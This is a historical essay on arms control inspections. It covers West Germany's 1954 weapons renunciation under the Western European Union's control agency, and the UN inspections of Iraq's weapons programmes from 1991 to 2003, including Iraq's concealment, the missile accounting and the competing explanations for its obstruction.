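In Adenauer's declaration, West Germany promised "not to manufacture in its territory" any atomic, biological or chemical weapons. The promise did not cover owning such weapons, buying them, or helping another country make them. The attached definitions also excluded equipment and materials used for civilian purposes or scientific research, so the declaration did not continue the occupation's controls on laboratories.

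Adenauer recalled in his memoirs that Dulles, by then the American secretary of state, came over to him after the declaration and said that it naturally applied only as long as circumstances stayed the same. Adenauer wrote that he agreed. The protocol contains no such condition.

British politicians soon noticed the gaps. In November 1954 a member of Parliament asked whether the limits covered West German stocks of atomic weapons as well as their manufacture. Eden replied that the WEU's new inspection agency could control possession too (Hansard 1954). In a December 1959 debate (Hansard 1959), the Labour member William Warbey pointed out that West Germany could still make nuclear weapons jointly with France on French soil. Robert Allan, a Foreign Office minister, answered that the inspectors would notice if France produced more than it was allowed. His answer was weak because nobody had set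 a limit for France.

Warbey was close to the truth. Raflik, in *Arms control*, describes a secret agreement of January 1957 in which the French and West German defence ministers promised close cooperation on weapons, including atomic ones. On 25 November 1957 France, West Germany and Italy signed an agreement. The French prime minister discussed nuclear cooperation with his British counterpart that day without mentioning the agreement, and the three governments informed the WEU only afterwards. In the spring of 1958 they agreed to share the cost of a uranium enrichment plant in France. Charles de Gaulle ended the nuclear cooperation after he returned to power that June.

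West Germany would probably not have broken its renunciation by taking part, because the work would have happened outside its territory. German companies had used much the same argument about Versailles in the 1920s. This time the foreign partners were two of the countries responsible for enforcing the limits.

### Protocols III and IV

Protocol III sorted weapons into three lists, which had different rules for making changes.

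| List | Weapons | Who had to comply | How the list could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex II | Atomic, biological and chemical | West Germany could not make them | The Council could update definitions, but had no procedure for lifting the ban |
| Annex III | Long-range and guided missiles, influence mines, larger warships, strategic bombers | West Germany could not make them | German request, recommendation by a NATO supreme commander, and a two-thirds vote of the Council |
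| Annex IV | Heavy arms, including tanks, guns above 90 mm, missiles and most military aircraft | All members, for stocks on the European mainland | Unanimous decision of the Council |

Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg intended to match West Germany's renunciation, according to a draft of 13 October 1954 summarised in CVCE's *Armaments control*, a guide to archive papers on the WEU. The protocol the governments signed ten days later includes only the German declaration.

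The protocol set precise limits on some weapons. West Germany could not build warships above 3,000 tons or submarines above 350 tons, but it could make anti-aircraft missiles up to two metres long with a range of no more than 32 km. The protocol also banned strategic bombers, but did not define them. From the late 1970s, while that ban was still in force, West German factories helped to build the Tornado, a strike aircraft that could carry nuclear bombs.

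Protocol IV set up the Agency for the Control of Armaments to verify that West Germany was not making the forbidden weapons and that no member held more heavy arms on the mainland than agreed. The Agency had to report any violation it found to the Council, which could ask for an explanation and decide on measures by majority vote. The protocol left the procedure for such measures "to be determined".

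The agreed levels were not very restrictive. For forces under NATO command, the Agency compared each country's figures with what NATO thought its units needed. For most forces under national command, it accepted the government's figures, provided they fitted the size and mission of the force. In those cases the Agency mainly checked whether governments had declared their weapons honestly.

### How the Agency worked

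Every year the Agency sent members questionnaires about their land, air and naval weapons, production plans, imports, exports and defence budgets. According to instructions issued by the Western European Union (1956), it wanted 15 copies of each reply in the first year, classified top secret. Staff compared the replies with NATO's annual review, American and Canadian reports on military aid, and the specialist press. They also checked planned and actual spending against production programmes, since a government secretly making missiles would have had to pay for them.

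The Western European Union's *Le contrôle des armements dans le cadre de l'Union de l'Europe occidentale* (1971), the Agency's own account, describes the inspections. A team usually had three experts. At least one spoke the language of the country and was usually a citizen of it, so a German inspector often took part in a visit to a German factory. The team explained its purpose to the people in charge, went through the stock records, compared them with the national declaration, and then counted the weapons or a sample of them. To check that a plant was not making a banned weapon with no civilian use, inspectors looked for signs of forbidden work. If a product also had civilian uses, they could compare quantities.

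The Agency had about 50 staff, including some 20 experts. In its first 15 years it carried out about 850 inspections, roughly 57 a year across all the mainland countries. The inspectors of the 1920s had made about that many in Germany every two days. Between 1966 and 1971 the Agency made 468 on-site checks, according to the Western European Union's *L'activité de l'Agence pour le contrôle des armements de l'U.E.O* (1972). Its annual cost rose over the same period from 2.9 million to 4.3 million francs.

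Hansard (1963) lists 20 inspections in West Germany in 1960, 18 in 1961 and 22 in 1962. The 1962 inspections included visits to three missile depots and three missile units. Outsiders knew more about the West German army than these numbers suggest, because NATO inspected the forces under its own command, which included nearly all of West Germany's combat units.

Under Protocol IV, inspectors were to have free access on demand and to visit at irregular intervals. In October 1954 newspapers told readers to expect "snap checks" (Papers Past). In practice the Agency always warned the national authorities beforehand. In May 1975 its inspectors gave a French aerospace company less than 24 hours' notice. The head of the inspection division advised against such short notice because the company had not had time to prepare its production figures.

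The Agency argued that familiarity made its checks more effective. As records accumulated, its experts could see whether a new figure fitted the old ones, and officials who knew the inspectors were more helpful. This is plausible for tanks and aircraft, which armies keep for years and in large numbers, but less convincing for a small secret laboratory, which might never appear in the records.

The Agency reported to the Council each year. The Council then reported to an assembly of members of the national parliaments, who could question the governments about what the inspectors had not been able to see.

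### What the Agency could not check

One gap in the inspections was that the Agency had to ask some private companies for permission before it inspected them, including companies that might have been making forbidden weapons. This was because a convention that the seven members signed in December 1957 never took effect. It would have set up a tribunal to hear companies' claims for damages from inspections and to rule on their refusals to admit inspectors. Edward Heath, then a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the convention was meant to give surprise inspections a proper legal basis (Hansard (1961)). All seven members had to ratify it. By late 1962 only Belgium, West Germany and Britain had done so, according to Hansard's *Western European Union Armaments Control*. A sixth country ratified it in 1966, but the seventh never did.

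The Agency also did little about the most dangerous weapons. In 1960 the Council extended checks to a provisional list of chemical weapons and products, but at the end of 1971 the Agency was still not checking atomic or biological weapons. British ministers nevertheless assured Parliament that there was no forbidden production in West Germany (e.g. Hansard, 1960), although for biological weapons this meant only that nobody had reported any.

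The Agency repeatedly asked for a nuclear expert but never managed to appoint one. France called the post unnecessary and premature in 1959, while the other governments supported it. The British government later said in Hansard (1962) that the conditions for fixing levels of nuclear stocks had not yet been met. This explains why the Agency was not counting French warheads, but not why it had no expert to verify West Germany's promise, which had been in force since 1955.

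Other inspectors partly filled the gap in the Agency's nuclear inspections. A minister told Parliament that Euratom, the European atomic energy community, had safeguards on all of West Germany's nuclear activities (Hansard, 1968). Allan argued in 1959 that West Germany could get fissile material only from Britain, the United States or Euratom, and that all three checked how it was used. The good evidence that West Germany was not making a bomb therefore came from outside the Agency.

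Once France began producing nuclear weapons, it was supposed to accept a ceiling on them set by majority vote of the Council. It refused after its first nuclear test in 1960. French diplomats argued that the United States had atomic weapons on the European mainland that the WEU did not control. In 1962 the French ambassador in London suggested describing the rule as discrimination against France. The summaries published by CVCE also mention an internal British note of 1966 on seven French "sins" against the WEU. France later left aircraft built for Israel and Argentina out of its declarations and would not let inspectors see its Pluton nuclear missiles.

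Britain was not much more cooperative. The Agency had no authority on British soil, and Britain claimed its depots on the mainland were NATO facilities, which only NATO could inspect. In 1957 Britain also decided to cut the forces it had promised to keep on the mainland. West Germany, contrary to French fears, took until the end of 1963 to form the 12 divisions it was allowed. Raflik concludes that most disputes in the Agency came from rivalry between France and Britain, and that the Agency helped restore trust between France and West Germany.

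### Lifting the conventional limits

West Germany began asking for changes to Annex III within three years. The dates in the table come from a later edition of the Western European Union's *Modified Brussels Treaty* (1954), which includes the amendments.

| Date | What West Germany could now make |
|---|---|
| May 1958 | Guided anti-tank missiles |
| October 1958 | One training ship of up to 5,000 tons |
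| October 1959 | Proximity fuses and more types of anti-aircraft missile |
| May 1961 | Eight destroyers and auxiliary ships of up to 6,000 tons; influence mines, which explode without contact when a ship passes |
| October 1962 and October 1963 | Larger submarines |
| October 1968 | Tactical air-to-surface missiles; other kinds of ship propulsion |
| September 1971 | Non-nuclear naval missiles with a range of up to 70 km |
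| September 1973 | Submarines of up to 1,800 tons |
| July 1980 | Warships of any kind |
| June 1984 | Missiles of any range and strategic bombers |

Changing the limits required the support of five of the seven members, so West Germany could not do it alone and France could not block it alone. The NATO supreme commanders who had to recommend each change were always American officers, so the United States in effect had a veto under a treaty it had not signed. The July 1980 vote was unanimous, according to Hansard (1980).

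By then the limits no longer restricted West Germany much. It was building large frigates under earlier amendments and buying missiles from the United States. In 1984 the French government wanted to revive the WEU as a forum for European defence, and rules that singled out West Germany were an obstacle. Ministers met in Rome that October to adapt the organisation to new tasks (Western European Union's *Document on institutional reform of WEU* (1984)). The Agency stopped checking conventional stocks at the beginning of 1986. The ban on making atomic, biological and chemical weapons stayed in place.

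### The renewal of 1990

East and West Germany signed the treaty on German unity in Moscow on 12 September 1990 with the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. In Article 3, the two German governments reaffirmed that they renounced making, possessing or controlling nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and declared that a united Germany would do the same.

The new wording closed most of the gaps that Warbey had found. West Germany had already closed the nuclear gap in 1975, when it ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons from anyone. It could still host American warheads, and German aircraft could train to deliver them in wartime, because the United States kept custody of the warheads in peacetime.

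Germany also agreed to reduce its forces to 370,000 within three to four years. It announced this figure at talks on conventional forces across Europe, and said it assumed that other countries would limit their troops in later negotiations. In 1992 they set themselves such limits, which Germany had sought in vain at Geneva sixty years earlier.

The treaty created no special inspectorate for Germany, which came under the same international inspections as other states without nuclear weapons and, after 1997, under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The WEU closed in 2011. Verdragenbank's *Protocol No. IV on the Agency of Western European Union* (1954), a Dutch treaty record, lists 30 June of that year as the date the Agency's protocol ended for the Netherlands.

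### Why West Germany kept to the limits

One explanation is that the regime was shared and brought benefits. West Germany had a vote on the Council and its own citizens among the inspectors. No member could exceed its troop ceiling unless all the others agreed. A West German government could defend these terms at home much more easily than Weimar politicians could defend Versailles.

But sharing cannot explain much of what happened after 1960. By then France was refusing nuclear checks and Britain had cut its forces. In October 1963 *The Times* of London raised the possibility that West Germany might use the French refusal as a reason to drop its own obligations. West Germany never did, although the refusal would have been a good excuse to leave if equal treatment had been essential.

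Some of the benefits also no longer gave West Germany a reason to comply. The Allies could hardly take back West German sovereignty after 1955, so its value cannot explain why West Germany still complied in 1970. Allied protection remained an incentive because West Germany needed it every year and could lose it.

This supports the other explanation, that the American alliance made cheating pointless. American troops defended West Germany, and by 1959 the West German army was receiving American missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, although the warheads stayed under allied control. A secret German bomb would have put this protection at risk and given the Soviet Union a reason to threaten West Germany.

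The agreements of 1957 fit this explanation quite well. West German ministers looked for a nuclear partner in Europe when they had begun to doubt American protection. There had been reports that Washington might cut its forces, and Britain was cutting its own. But the agreements also show that "pointless" is too strong, because some ministers saw a use for nuclear weapons that did not depend on the United States, and they pursued it in a way that the 1954 wording allowed.

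The alliance explains West Germany's nuclear restraint better than its conventional restraint. West Germany would not have lost American protection by building a destroyer over the limit. But it had no need to build one secretly, because it could ask for permission and expect to get it, through a procedure that German naval officers in the 1920s did not have.

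## Proof of absence: Iraq under Resolution 687, 1991–2003

Iraq's government lied to inspectors from its first declaration, whereas the Western European Union's inspectors rarely had reason to think that West Germany was lying to them. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of the weapons it had hidden, along with many of the records, and so got rid of the best evidence that the weapons were gone. It then spent more than a decade trying to convince the United Nations that they no longer existed, which was largely true.

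### What Iraq had to give up

Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, all ballistic missiles with ranges above 150 km, and any nuclear weapons or material usable in them. It also covered the factories and research behind these weapons. UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999), a report on nearly eight years of work, describes a three-step system in which Iraq would disclose everything it had, and inspectors would verify the disclosure and then supervise the destruction of the weapons. Iraq had 15 days to make its first declaration.

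UNSCOM dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the IAEA with the nuclear programme. But UNSCOM also helped choose which nuclear sites to inspect and recruited experts in weapons design for the IAEA's teams. Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, blames this arrangement for "turf battles" that were at times openly hostile. Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, thinks UNSCOM should have led all the inspections, with the IAEA as its adviser.

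The resolution did not specify the inspectors' rights, so UN officials drafted the rules afterwards. Iraq accepted them on 14 May 1991 under heavy pressure from the Security Council. Inspectors could go to any site without notice, whether or not Iraq had declared it. They could keep documents, take samples and photographs, interview people, install cameras and fly over the country. The Allied inspectors of the 1920s had similar access, but they could not survey a country from high altitude or test a piece of metal for traces of nerve gas.

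The Council soon added to these powers. In August 1991, after Iraq's first declarations proved inadequate, it passed Resolution 707, demanding "full, final and complete disclosure" and immediate access to records. In October, it passed Resolution 715, approving plans to monitor Iraqi industry indefinitely so that Iraq could not rebuild its banned weapons programmes. Iraq rejected long-term monitoring as a breach of its sovereignty until November 1993.

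The economic sanctions imposed after Iraq invaded Kuwait stayed in force to make Iraq comply. *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021) notes that the war damage to Iraq's infrastructure, which was greater than American officials had anticipated, contributed to an acute humanitarian crisis. Under paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, other countries could buy Iraqi oil again once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), describes a split in the Council over this condition. The United States and Britain, which could each veto any relief, wanted proof of complete disarmament first, while France and Russia wanted to ease the sanctions in stages to reward partial compliance.

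### How the inspectors worked

Governments lent UNSCOM and the IAEA hundreds of weapons experts, usually for a few weeks at a time. Teams ranged from three people to more than 50. Tucker describes a typical surprise inspection. The team first studied a map of the site drawn from aerial photographs, then took a roundabout route so that its Iraqi escorts would not guess the destination. On arrival, the inspectors told the workers to stay where they were, while helicopter crews watched the perimeter in case anyone tried to remove equipment. The inspectors searched the buildings, questioned the staff and, at some plants, took samples.

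Inspectors found it hard to surprise Iraq. They needed helicopters to reach distant sites, and Iraq insisted on 15 hours' notice of flights so that its air defences would not fire on them. The inspectors announced a large block of airspace instead of a destination, but this still gave Iraq a clue about where they were going. Iraqi agents also bugged hotel rooms and offices, tapped telephones and infiltrated UNSCOM's staff. Tucker thinks this helps to explain why inspectors repeatedly found nothing at suspected hiding places after 1992. Another reason is that Iraq had already destroyed most of the weapons, which the inspectors could not confirm at the time.

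The United States lent UNSCOM a U-2 high-altitude aircraft, which began regular flights over Iraq in September 1991. UNSCOM's analysts could keep the U-2's film, whereas they could only look at American satellite photographs. But UNSCOM had to tell the American government in advance which places it wanted to photograph, so Washington knew where the inspectors were looking.

Foreign companies' sales records provided some of the best evidence on biological weapons. Suppliers told UNSCOM that in 1988 Iraq had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. UNSCOM could account for only 22 tonnes. Iraq said the other 17 had gone to regional clinics, all of which had burned down in riots after the war. But Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so 17 tonnes would have lasted them more than 85 years. The media had also arrived in drums of 25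 to 100 kg, although they spoil quickly once opened and hospitals normally buy them in packages of a kilogram or less.

UNSCOM had to decide what to do with dual-use equipment, as the Allies had in Germany. At a project that had tried to copy Soviet missile engines, it identified more than a hundred machines. In February 1995 it ordered the destruction of five that shaped or joined engine parts, and banned another eleven from any missile work. It released nearly a hundred ordinary lathes, presses and welding machines, because Iraq could use them for civilian work and could easily replace them. UNSCOM could be lenient because it was staying in Iraq to monitor. It tagged the eleven machines, and elsewhere it installed cameras that sent pictures of dozens of factories to its centre in Baghdad.

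### Calutrons and the car park

The early nuclear inspections produced the most dramatic confrontations. In June 1991 an IAEA team looked for calutrons, electromagnetic uranium separators of the kind the United States had used at Oak Ridge. Few Western analysts expected anyone to use them again. The team saw the equipment on Iraqi army trucks but could not get into the barracks where the trucks had gone. American satellite intelligence helped the team find the trucks at another base just as they were leaving. The inspectors chased the trucks, and Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads.

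On 24 September another IAEA team found documents on the design of a nuclear weapon in a Baghdad office building. Iraqi soldiers would not let the inspectors leave with the papers, and kept the team in the car park for four days. Iraq gave way when the inspectors refused to leave without the documents.

Later confrontations were less productive. The inspectors' formal right to unlimited access was of little use if Iraq could delay a search long enough to remove the evidence. In July 1992 Iraq kept inspectors out of the Agriculture Ministry for 17 days, until the Security Council threatened military action. In March 1996 it delayed a search of another ministry for 18 hours. UNSCOM's deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, acknowledged that any incriminating papers there had probably been destroyed by the time the team got in.

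### The secret destruction of 1991

In April 1991 Iraq had 133 operational long-range missiles. It declared 48 and hid 85, according to a table by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). It also hid all its biological weapons. In early July 1991 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of military industry, ordered the destruction of many of the hidden weapons. Iraqis blew up missiles in the desert and melted components in foundries, with no inspectors present. This was a further breach of Resolution 687, which required international supervision of the destruction.

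Iraq admitted to this destruction in March 1992 and later claimed that it had only wanted to remove items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process" with UNSCOM. Pauly, using official papers and recordings of Saddam's meetings captured in 2003, finds a similar but less innocent motive. Kamel had argued that Iraq should declare only what the inspectors already knew about. Iraq therefore destroyed the rest, and many of the records, so that its holdings would match its false declaration.

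Even the admission of March 1992 was incomplete. Iraq kept some tools and parts for making missile engines until that spring, then secretly destroyed them too. It also falsely said it had destroyed five mobile launchers in July 1991, and changed the date to October 1991 only after UNSCOM challenged its story in 1997. Each correction gave the inspectors another reason to doubt the rest of the account.

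### The biological admission

For four years Iraq denied ever having had a biological weapons programme. On 1 July 1995, after UNSCOM had presented its evidence, Iraq admitted to making biological agents but still denied putting them into weapons. After Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan on 7 August, Iraq acknowledged filling 25 missile warheads and 157 bombs with biological agents.

Kamel met UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, in Amman. According to a news report quoted by Tucker, Kamel recognised Ekéus's interpreter as one of his own spies and refused to speak in front of him. Kamel told UNSCOM that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons on his orders. The public did not learn of this claim until *Newsweek* reported it in early 2003.

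Iraqi officials directed inspectors to crates of documents, videotapes and equipment on a chicken farm owned by Kamel, and blamed him for hiding them. The files were genuine, but Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's work on uranium centrifuges, later said that officials had staged the discovery by driving the crates there after Kamel left.

The revelations also showed that UNSCOM had badly misjudged some of its own results. Inspectors had been visiting Al Hakam, a desert factory that supposedly made animal feed and a bacterial pesticide. Some had doubted that it could make germ weapons because it had so few safety measures, but Iraq had produced thousands of litres of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin there. UNSCOM blew up the factory in June 1996. In 1999 it acknowledged that it had to revise earlier favourable findings because it had generally reached them by taking Iraq's declarations at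 face value.

### Counting 819 missiles

UNSCOM now put more effort into drawing up a material balance for each type of weapon, an account that the Allies had lacked in Germany. The clearest balance is for the Scud missiles that the Soviet Union supplied between 1974 and 1988. Iraq declared 819, and UNSCOM checked the account partly against the supplier's delivery data and engine serial numbers.

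| What happened to the missiles | Number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training and other uses before 1980 | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Fired in the war with Iran, 1980–88 | 516 | Iraqi documents; independent sources for some |
| Tests and experiments, 1985–90 | 69 | Iraqi documents; independent sources for some |
| Fired in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93 | Iraqi documents; independent sources for nearly all |
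| Destroyed under supervision, July 1991 | 48 | Inspectors watched |
| Destroyed secretly, July and October 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents; remains of 83 engines |
| Total | 819 | |

This account balanced on paper, since the first five entries add up to 734 and leave exactly the 85 missiles that Iraq said it had destroyed in secret. But UNSCOM wanted physical proof, so in 1996 and 1997 it dug up the places where Iraq had buried the wreckage and sent pieces to laboratories. It identified the remains of 83 engines, leaving two missiles unconfirmed. In November 1997 UNSCOM's members said they were satisfied that Iraq had "effectively accounted for" 817 of the 819 missiles.

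The two missing engines did not prove that Iraq still had two missiles, because an explosion could have left pieces too small to identify, or Iraqi soldiers could have miscounted. Finding all 85 engines would not have proved that Iraq had no missiles left either, because the largest entry in the account, the 516 missiles fired at Iran, relied heavily on Iraqi documents. If Iraq had overstated that number by 1 per cent, it could have kept five missiles and the account would still have balanced.

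The figures for related equipment were less complete. UNSCOM could not find the remains of about 50 conventional warheads that Iraq claimed to have destroyed. Iraq also had no documents for the destruction of 137 tonnes of fuel and 407 tonnes of oxidiser, the chemical that lets rocket fuel burn. Iraq could use these propellants only in Scud-type missiles, so UNSCOM reasoned that if Iraq still had them, it probably still had missiles. After the 2003 invasion, the CIA found another explanation for the missing documents, which would have revealed that Iraq had made its own oxidiser before 1991, something it had never declared.

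By June 1998 inspectors had excavated every site where Iraq said warhead remains might be. Only new records, or finding the hidden items if they existed, could close the remaining gaps. Iraq said it had no more records, but it had said this before about records that later turned up. If the records really were gone, Iraq could do nothing more to persuade the inspectors.

Chemical weapons were harder to count because Iraq had used so many. In July 1998 an inspector found an air force document suggesting that Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document back. For biological weapons, UNSCOM said it could not draw up a balance because it had no reliable figures for what Iraq had produced or what had happened to it.

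In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that it still had banned weapons or certify that it had disarmed. UNSCOM refused because Iraq controlled the most important information and could benefit from withholding it. This was reasonable, but it left Iraq with no definite point at which it would have done enough. That June UNSCOM had listed priority issues for the remaining work, but it warned that resolving them would not amount to a full accounting.

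The IAEA was closer to a conclusion on the nuclear programme. It had removed all known weapons-usable uranium and plutonium from Iraq by early 1994, and in 1997 it reported no indication that Iraq could still produce meaningful amounts of either. It accepted that some uncertainty was inevitable in trying to prove the absence of things that were easy to hide. This position was easier to defend for a nuclear programme, which needed large plants, than for a biological one, which could grow bacteria in a few rented rooms.

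### Palaces, spies and bombs

After Kamel's defection, UNSCOM investigated how Iraq had hidden its weapons as well as where they were. It found that the Special Republican Guard and the security services, which also protected Saddam, had helped with the concealment. In June 1996 Iraq refused to let inspectors into five Guard bases, then agreed after talks between Ekéus and Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz. According to Pauly, Iraqi leaders saw the new investigation as proof that the United States was using inspections to prepare the overthrow of their government.

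The dispute spread to Saddam's palaces in late 1997. The United States and Britain were preparing to bomb Iraq when the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, negotiated an agreement in Baghdad in February 1998. It allowed inspectors to enter eight "presidential sites" if diplomats went with them. Annan also promised to bring the lifting of sanctions to the Council's full attention, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Anatomy of Clinton's Failure in Iraq*, an advocacy paper hostile to the agreement. David Kay, who had led the IAEA team in the car park, complained that Annan could not be both Saddam's "bail bondsman" and the person enforcing the terms. The inspectors visited the palaces that spring and found no banned weapons.

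Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States, and this turned out to be partly true. UNSCOM had good reasons to take information from governments, and from 1996 it also used radio scanners to listen to Iraqi units suspected of moving hidden material. But in March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had hidden listening devices in the equipment that relayed UNSCOM's camera pictures, and used them to intercept Iraqi military communications without UNSCOM's knowledge. Unnamed American officials acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence in this way.

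The spying gave Iraq a legitimate reason to keep inspectors away from military and security sites, though it did not make UNSCOM's findings about weapons false. Even an honest Iraqi government would have hesitated to let inspectors examine the president's bodyguard units while their equipment was sending information to a country that wanted the president overthrown.

Iraq stopped cooperating with inspections in August 1998, resumed in November under threat of attack, and then obstructed the inspectors again. On 15 December UNSCOM's new chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was not fully cooperating. Butler withdrew the inspectors on 16 December on American advice, contrary to Pauly's statement that Iraq kicked them out. Just afterwards, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox. Many of the targets were security and military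 headquarters, not weapons factories. Iraq then refused to let UNSCOM return.

### UNMOVIC's inspections

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees instead of experts on loan from governments. The Council also offered to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated on the main remaining tasks for 120 days. Iraq rejected the offer and readmitted inspectors only in November 2002, when the United States was preparing to invade and some American experts were proposing to send troops with the inspection teams.

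UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a 173-page working document, groups about 100 open questions under 29 headings and suggests what Iraq could do about each. Some of the inspectors' doubts had grown since 1998. UNSCOM had accepted Iraq's statement that it used 14 Scuds as targets in an anti-missile project, but UNMOVIC questioned whether Iraq would have used valuable missiles that way. This raised the number of imported missiles in doubt from two to 16, although nobody had found any sign of a hidden one. UNMOVIC also rejected Iraq's claim that the missing propellant would by then be useless.

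UNMOVIC had no declared weapons or factories to check from the four years without inspections, so it had to "verify the absence" of new activity. Foreign governments gave it reports of secret laboratories underground and on trucks. Inspectors searched some of the underground sites with ground-penetrating radar but found nothing of interest. The truck reports were nearly impossible to check because Iraq had thousands of similar vehicles on its roads. The main source for the truck story, an Iraqi engineer living in Germany, later admitted he had made it up.

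The inspectors did find banned missiles. Iraq had tested its new Al Samoud 2 to 183 km, and outside experts confirmed in February 2003 that it could exceed the 150 km limit. Iraq began destroying the missiles on 1 March, the deadline set by UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, and had destroyed 16 within days, according to UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles* (2003). The total later reached 58 (UN News' *3 more Iraqi missiles destroyed under UN supervision*). Iraq was giving up working weapons while American troops gathered on its border, which is hard to explain if it was determined to defy the inspectors whatever the consequences.

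Interviews went less well. UNMOVIC held ten private interviews in the first weeks of March, but five others did not take place because the Iraqis insisted on conditions. The IAEA reported that one chemical researcher wanted to tape the conversation. A tape would have let him prove to his own government that he had said nothing wrong, but it would have defeated the purpose of a private interview.

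On 7 March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. UNMOVIC had found no banned chemical or biological activity since 1998, but would not rule it out. The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched for banned weapons with a staff of well over a thousand. In October 2004 Duelfer, formerly of UNSCOM, presented its main report, which concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles and no active chemical, biological or nuclear programmes when the war began (RFE/RL, *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded*, 2004). Kerr's *Final Iraq Report Downplays Brain Drain* reports that additions published the following April supported this conclusion but warned about missing equipment and scientists.

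The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq's capability had been "essentially destroyed in 1991". It also found that Saddam wanted to rebuild that capability after sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran. The first finding suggests that the invasion was unnecessary for disarmament, and the second suggests that the inspectors would have had to stay in Iraq for a long time.

It is also difficult to say how much of the disarmament the inspections achieved. According to the Project on Defense Alternatives, a research group, UNSCOM and the IAEA destroyed or supervised the destruction of 57 missiles, 50 warheads and the Al Hakam plant. UNSCOM also disposed of tens of thousands of chemical munitions. Iraq destroyed much of the rest itself, but partly because inspectors were looking for it, and Iraq might have rebuilt its factories without monitoring.

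### Why Iraq behaved as if it were guilty

If Iraq had few banned weapons left after 1991, its obstruction of the inspectors needs explaining. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that Iraq's earlier lies had left it without a good option. The sanctions would continue if it kept denying the lies, but confessing would prove that it had deceived the inspectors and make relief even less likely.

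The events of 1995 fit this argument. After Kamel's defection, Iraq made its largest disclosure ever, including biological weapons that the inspectors had not suspected. Western officials took this as evidence that there was more to find. A 2004 CIA review, which Pauly cites, concluded that the revelations had strengthened their belief that Iraq was a skilled deceiver.

Braut-Hegghammer adds that Saddam could not fully control his own officials. He ordered full cooperation with the inspectors in August 1995, but officials continued to act as if they had something to hide. They had spent years carrying out orders to conceal the programmes, and feared that a new disclosure might anger Saddam even if he had authorised it. Inspectors who saw a nervous official removing papers could not tell whether he was hiding a weapon, covering up an old lie or protecting himself.

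Pauly puts more of the blame on Iraq's opponents. He argues that threats work only if the target believes that complying will end the punishment, and he calls the difficulty of convincing it the assurance dilemma. Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in November 1993, hoping the Council would lift sanctions, but the Council did not. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that Washington did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made removing Saddam's government official US policy. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

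American domestic politics made a credible promise to relax sanctions difficult. In Pauly's account, a former State Department official says Congress would have attacked the administration for any large relaxation, which is much what the Iraqis had concluded. Ekéus later said UNSCOM's biggest problem was persuading the Iraqis to cooperate.

The assurance problem explains Iraq's conduct in the late 1990s better than its conduct in 1991. Iraq hid two-thirds of its missile force in April 1991, before it had seen whether the Council would keep its side of the arrangement. Pauly attributes Iraq's conduct in this first period to a wish to keep the option of rebuilding. Saddam also misrepresented what Iraq had done, even in private. In a recording from August 1991, he complained that he had "given them everything" and received nothing in return, but Iraq still had some missiles and launchers that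 it did not destroy until October.

Pauly treats Kamel's defection as a test of the theory. Iraq admitted much more once it thought its opponents already knew its secrets, even though international support for sanctions was weakening. This fits Pauly's view that Iraq feared punishment for telling its opponents something new. But almost any liar will confess to what he can no longer hide, so the test does not distinguish the assurance problem from simpler explanations. Pauly also accepts that the theory does not explain why Saddam readmitted inspectors in 2002, when he had little reason to think this would save him.

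Braut-Hegghammer and Pauly would probably disagree about the effect of the gradual sanctions relief that France and Russia wanted. On Pauly's account, this relief should have encouraged Iraq to disclose more. If frightened officials and missing records were the main obstacle, Iraq's disclosures would have stayed confused even with a better offer. The Council never tried gradual relief, so the evidence cannot settle the question.

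Another explanation, which became popular after the invasion, is that Saddam deliberately left it unclear whether he still had chemical and biological weapons because he wanted Iran to think he did. After his capture, he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about American reactions to his refusal to readmit inspectors. This fits the Survey Group's finding that he saw Iran as the main threat.

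But Pauly found no new evidence of such a bluff in the captured records. Iraq spent years telling the world that it had disarmed, which would have undermined any bluff meant to frighten Iran. In late 1998 Saddam assured his own advisers that Iraq had no hidden weapons left, "not even one screw". His remark to the FBI may help explain why he kept inspectors out between 1998 and 2002. It does little to explain the missing records or the false declarations, most of which date from the period when he was trying to get sanctions lifted.

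### What the inspectors could have known

The inspectors had good reasons for their doubts, even if the Survey Group's findings make those doubts look exaggerated. Iraq said in the 1990s that it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas, and that the gas would have decayed anyway. UNSCOM then recovered a dozen similar shells, and tests in 1998 found that the gas was still 94 to 97 per cent pure. A fruitless search also proved little. Inspectors were right when they found no biological weapons programme in 2003, but they had also found none in 1994, when they overlooked Al Hakam.

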